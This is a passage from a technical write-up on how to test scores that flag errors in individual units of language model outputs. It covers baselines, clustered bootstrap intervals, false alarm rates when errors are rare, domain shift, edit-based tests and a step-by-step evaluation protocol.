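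The baseline on the catalogue task was already close to 1, so the gains there would have been small however much information the hidden states contained. The small gains do mean that a high AUROC for the probe alone would have been poor evidence that its user needs access to hidden states.

A test must also rule out a weak combined baseline. If the baseline did worse than one of its own sources, almost any new input could appear to help. Li and colleagues therefore checked that its AUROC was no more than 0.02 below that of any source, a limit they set before looking at the labels.

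Controls can also reveal a signal that pooled results hide. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether hidden states predict a correct answer early in a model's reasoning. The hidden states added little across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. The equivalent result for units would be a small gain in pooled AUROC but a clear gain within responses, which would be valuable for locating errors.

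Besides topic and difficulty, the type of question, such as short-answer or multiple-choice, can be a shortcut for predicting whether a model will be right, as *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) points out. The paper describes some shortcuts as too subtle to list in advance and proposes a way to estimate their total effect without human inspection. For unit-level scores, a classifier trained only on the prompt would be a useful start, but it gives every unit in a response the same score. Testing for shortcuts within a response also requires a classifier that uses the text of each unit.

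### Error bars for units that share a response

A test set with thousands of units may contain much less information than its size suggests, because units in one response share a topic, a writer and often a chain of mistakes. The test of the Persian medical model Gaokerena-V, for example, had 1,951 claims from only 50 answers, or about 39 per answer.

If there are m units per response and the correctness of two units from the same response has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average accuracy is larger than for independent units by a factor of

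1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 39 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 4.8. The 1,951 claims would carry about as much information as 400 independent ones, and a standard error that ignored the correlation would be less than half the correct size. The formula doesn't apply exactly to AUROC, but ignoring the correlation makes AUROC's standard error too small as well.

A bootstrap that resamples whole responses doesn't require an estimate of ρ. Researchers draw responses at random with replacement, keep all the units of each one, and recompute the AUROC. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval. To compare two scores, they compute both on the same resampled responses and record the difference. Li and colleagues do this for their catalogue task by resampling each prompt together with all its responses.

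The units of a response should also be all in the training data or all in the test data, so that a trained function can't rely on having memorized which responses were unreliable.

### False alarms when errors are rare

AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, but the usefulness of a flag does. Obeso and colleagues report that their best probes on long answers reach roughly 70% recall with roughly 10% false alarms. The table applies those rates to 1,000 units.

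| Share of units that are wrong | Errors flagged | Right units flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 | 50 | 88% |
| 20% | 140 | 80 | 64% |
| 5% | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| 2% | 14 | 98 | 13% |

An error rate of 2% is realistic for some tasks, since GPT-5 got about that share of fields wrong when it extracted personal information. At that rate, seven out of eight flags would be false alarms, and reviewers might start to ignore them. For half the flags to be right when 5% of units are wrong, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 3.7% with no loss of recall.

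A score with many false alarms can still save work. If 5% of units are wrong, a reviewer would read 130 flagged units to find 35 errors, but would have to read about 700 units at random to find as many. Whether this is good enough depends on how much work it takes to read a unit and on what happens to the 15 unflagged errors. Automatically deleting flagged units is riskier than reviewing them, because it would remove 95 correct units along with the 35 errors.

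Studies often use prompts that provoke many errors, or balance their test sets so that half the units are wrong. Both choices make the results more precise, but they also raise the share of flags that are right. A study should therefore report recall and the false alarm rate at a fixed threshold, so that operators can recalculate that share using the error rate of their own system. The result is still an estimate, because errors in easier material may be harder to detect.

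### New domains, models and labellers

A random split into training and test data measures how a score performs on material like its training data. An operator usually also needs to know how it will perform on other subjects, document types or models. Performance drops by very different amounts across these changes. When *Grounding Probes* left one language model's answers out of training, AUROC on that model's answers fell by roughly 0.02. Its probes also reached 0.84 to 0.94 on a separate set of question-answering data. The field-scoring function in *VERDICT*, however, fell from 0.94 on familiar document types to 0.61 on shareholding notices. Good performance on a new model is therefore weak evidence of good performance in a new domain, and the two need separate tests.

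Splitting the data by prompt may not ensure that the test material is new. In the main catalogue test by Li and colleagues, the same code could appear in both training and test responses, so a classifier could remember which codes were invented. They also ran versions with Qwen that grouped the data by code. A study of biographies could likewise keep every mention of a person or institution on one side of the split.

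Researchers should hold out a labelling method as well. They might test a function trained on one model's labels against labels from people, from a different model with access to sources, or from tasks with exact answers. The uncertainty head trained on Qwen3 8B's own labels for reasoning steps passed a limited version of this test, in which DeepSeek-R1 made the test labels.

A shift can also ruin a threshold without changing the ranking. If all scores for a new type of form are a little lower, the old threshold might flag 30% of correct fields instead of 10%. If recall stays at 70% and 5% of fields are wrong, only 11% of the flags will be right. A test should apply the threshold to new data as the operator would, before anyone adjusts it to the new labels.

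### Whether the score responds to an error

Editing a unit gives more direct evidence of what its score depends on. *ConfProBench* (Zhou, Chang and Wu, 2025) tests two properties of confidence in single reasoning steps. Confidence should stay the same when a step is reworded without changing its meaning, and should be lower when a step contains an error.

The researchers collected step-by-step solutions to 1,200 school and competition problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Fourteen models that accept text and images judged each step and gave a probability that it was correct. For a third of the problems, GPT-4o replaced ordinary words in each step with synonyms. For another third, it changed the sentence structure, for instance from active to passive. For the rest, the researchers rotated, rescaled or otherwise altered the images. They checked all the changes by hand to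 make sure they preserved the meaning.

They measured the response to errors by taking the average probability for correct steps minus the average for steps with a given type of error, then averaging that difference over seven types of error already in the solutions. The table gives results for five of the models. The second column is the share of steps whose confidence moved by more than 0.01 after a harmless change, and the third is the share whose confidence moved by more than 0.2.

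| Model | Any change | Large change | Gap between correct and wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16% | 1.7% | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 16% | 0.04% | 0.16 |
| InternVL3-38B | 62% | 6.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35% | 1.5% | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 5.2% | 0.48 |

The smallest Qwen model has fairly stable confidence, but it gives almost the same confidence to right and wrong steps. A score of 0.9 for every step would be perfectly stable, but it couldn't distinguish right steps from wrong ones. Stability is useful only if confidence also responds clearly to errors, as it does with GPT-4.1. Some models even give higher confidence to errors than to correct steps. For example, MiniCPM-V 2.6 gave steps that misunderstood the question a probability 0.22 higher, on average, than correct steps.

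The gap in the last column is a difference between averages, so it has the weakness seen with edited programs, where the model with the largest gap was the worst at ranking the error first. It also compares steps from different problems, and wrong steps may come mostly from hard problems. Zhou and colleagues could separate the effect of a step's correctness from that of the problem's difficulty by computing an AUROC among the steps of each solution.

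A stricter test would score units again after three kinds of edit: rewording a correct unit, making a correct unit wrong, and replacing one wrong value with another. Suppose confidence in "born in 1958", which is correct, falls by 0.02 when the wording changes and by 0.30 when the year is changed to 1959. If confidence also falls by 0.25 when an answer that already said 1959 is changed to 1960, then most of the 0.30 fall came from contradicting what the model originally wrote, and only about 0.05 would be due to the year becoming wrong.

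Errors inserted by editing are often easier to detect or more unusual than the mistakes models make themselves, so this test can't replace a test on unedited model output. But it can show that a score with a good AUROC responds mainly to wording or to the model's own choices.

### A test protocol

1. **Choose the material.** Use one set of tasks with exact answers and one set of natural outputs from the intended use. Keep the natural error rate in the final test.
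2. **Check the labels.** Have people label about 500 units without seeing the scores or the automatic labels. An agreement rate near 84% would then have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Include text that the automatic labeller skipped, and check whether its mistakes are more common in long, obscure or late units.
3. **Divide the data by response.** Keep all units from one response together, and hold out at least one domain, one model and one labelling method.
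4. **Fit the baselines.** Give the same classifier only position, only length, only the prompt, only the unit's text, and only token probabilities. Then fit a combined baseline and add the new signal to it.
5. **Measure ranking and calibration separately.** Report AUROC both pooled and within responses, the Brier skill score, and the share of units that are wrong. Fix a threshold on separate data and report its recall and false alarm rate.
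6. **Resample whole responses.** Give a 95% interval for the difference between the new score and the best baseline, using the same resampled responses for both.
7. **Edit some units.** Compare the effect of harmless rewording, of making a correct unit wrong, and of exchanging one wrong value for another.

For a score meant to locate errors, the most important result is its lead over the best baseline within responses from the held-out domain. If the interval for that lead includes zero, the test hasn't shown that the new signal helps.
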